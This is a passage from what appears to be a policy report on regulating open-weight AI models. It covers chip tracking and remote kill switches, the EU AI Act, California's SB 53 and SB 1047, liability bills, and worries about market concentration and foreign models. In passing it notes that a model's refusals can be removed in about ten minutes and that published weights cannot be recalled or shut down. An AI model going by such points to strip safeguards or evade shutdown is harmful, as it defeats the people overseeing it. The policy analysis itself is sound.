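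China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 and asked it to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American calls to track chips, and said experts had found that Nvidia's chips could already be located and shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches. It also argued against adding them, saying that hackers could exploit a hidden switch and that customers would stop trusting American technology. Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the H20.

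Nvidia has since developed software that can estimate a chip's location from the delay in its responses, but customers choose whether to install it. That suits a data centre that wants to track its equipment. A smuggler wouldn't install it, so the software can't enforce export rules unless a law makes it compulsory.

Congress was still dealing with the problem in December 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, denied at hearings that he knew a company called Megaspeed was diverting Nvidia chips to China. Hashim and colleagues report that Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged his earlier statement that he had "counted every one" of the chips shipped to Megaspeed. Reliable location checks would have made that claim much easier to verify.

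Location checks would do little about misuse by ordinary users, because a chip's location doesn't reveal which model it is running or what the user is asking. A remote off switch would be more powerful but crude. The authorities could disable a smuggled data centre, but to stop a dangerous model on home computers they would have to disable millions of graphics cards, including those of people who only play games. Buyers have good reason to choose a chip without the switch if they can get one. Some data-centre owners might want a switch as protection against theft, as phone owners do, if they controlled it themselves.

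Chip controls could still indirectly reduce the number of dangerous open models. In July, Anthropic published Amodei's reply to the open-weights letter. He argued that Chinese companies cannot train more powerful models than American ones without American chips, so export controls slow the development of models that US law can't reach. But Kimi K3 came close to the best American models despite those controls, so the controls have not kept powerful open weights from users.

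### What the law asks of a developer that has lost control

The European Union's AI Act exempts developers of free, open-source models from some paperwork. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) notes that the exemption does not cover models the law classes as posing systemic risk. By default, these are models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Their developers must assess and reduce serious risks, whether or not they publish the weights. According to Özcan and colleagues, the final code of practice encourages these developers to focus on safeguards before release and on warning the companies that use their models, because developers can hardly monitor published models.

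Some of the Act's powers are much weaker once the weights are public. The European Commission can order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but the developer cannot recall private copies. People who alter a model also mostly escape the rules, because under the Commission's guidelines they normally take on a developer's duties only if they use more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Removing a model's refusals in ten minutes takes far less. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, as *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* explains.

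California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. It covers open-weight models but doesn't forbid publishing them or require an off switch. Open-weight developers may have few incidents to report, because they can't see what happens on other people's machines. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect California's choices in applying the law to affect policy elsewhere. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 2027.

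An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. After open-source developers objected, legislators limited the requirement to copies under the developer's control, and the governor vetoed the bill in 2024. Even the stricter version could only have discouraged developers from publishing unrevocable copies, because it could not have made those copies revocable.

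The SAFE AI Act could also discourage open-weight releases by making developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. A company that hosts its model can limit this risk by monitoring the model and fixing faults. An open-weight developer could face claims over copies it cannot monitor or update, unless the final law excludes altered models or gives developers a defence for careful testing.

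### Would stricter rules favour a few companies and foreign models?

Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that rules penalising open weights would concentrate power in a few closed-model companies, which could then shape further rules to keep competitors out. It also warns that the United States would lose influence over open models to other countries. Masnick's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) accuses Anthropic of opposing a ban while trying to prohibit everything that makes open-weight models good.

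The argument about concentration is strongest when a rule imposes the same cost on every developer. A $5 million audit would barely affect OpenAI but might force a startup to close. Lawmakers can avoid much of this problem by exempting weaker models and smaller companies. The original FRONTIER Act set different duties for developers of different sizes, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Amodei's proposal would also exempt less capable models developed by startups and universities.

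Exemptions don't remove all of the disadvantage for open-weight developers. A closed-model company can release a dangerous model behind filters, while an open-weight developer with an equally dangerous model would have to remove the dangerous knowledge or keep the weights private. At the highest levels of capability, a fair test would therefore still favour closed companies. The difference in risk may justify this, but it gives those companies a commercial reason to ask for a low threshold. An independent body should set the threshold and publish the evidence for it.

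The concern about foreign models is harder to answer. Chinese developers already make most of the leading open-weight models, so a rule that applied only to American developers would leave users plenty of alternatives. Brookings compares a ban on Chinese models to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it says have raised prices and reduced choice for American drivers. A ban on model weights would also be much harder to enforce, because customs officers can stop a car at a port but not every copy of a file.

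A law could require American hosts and download sites to offer only tested models, whether the developer was in America, China or elsewhere. It would reach most businesses, which have reasons to obey the law, but criminals could still find an untested model on a foreign site. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons because an epidemic would threaten it too. Chinese researchers are also working on the technical side. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, developed the removable experts for Qwen3.5.
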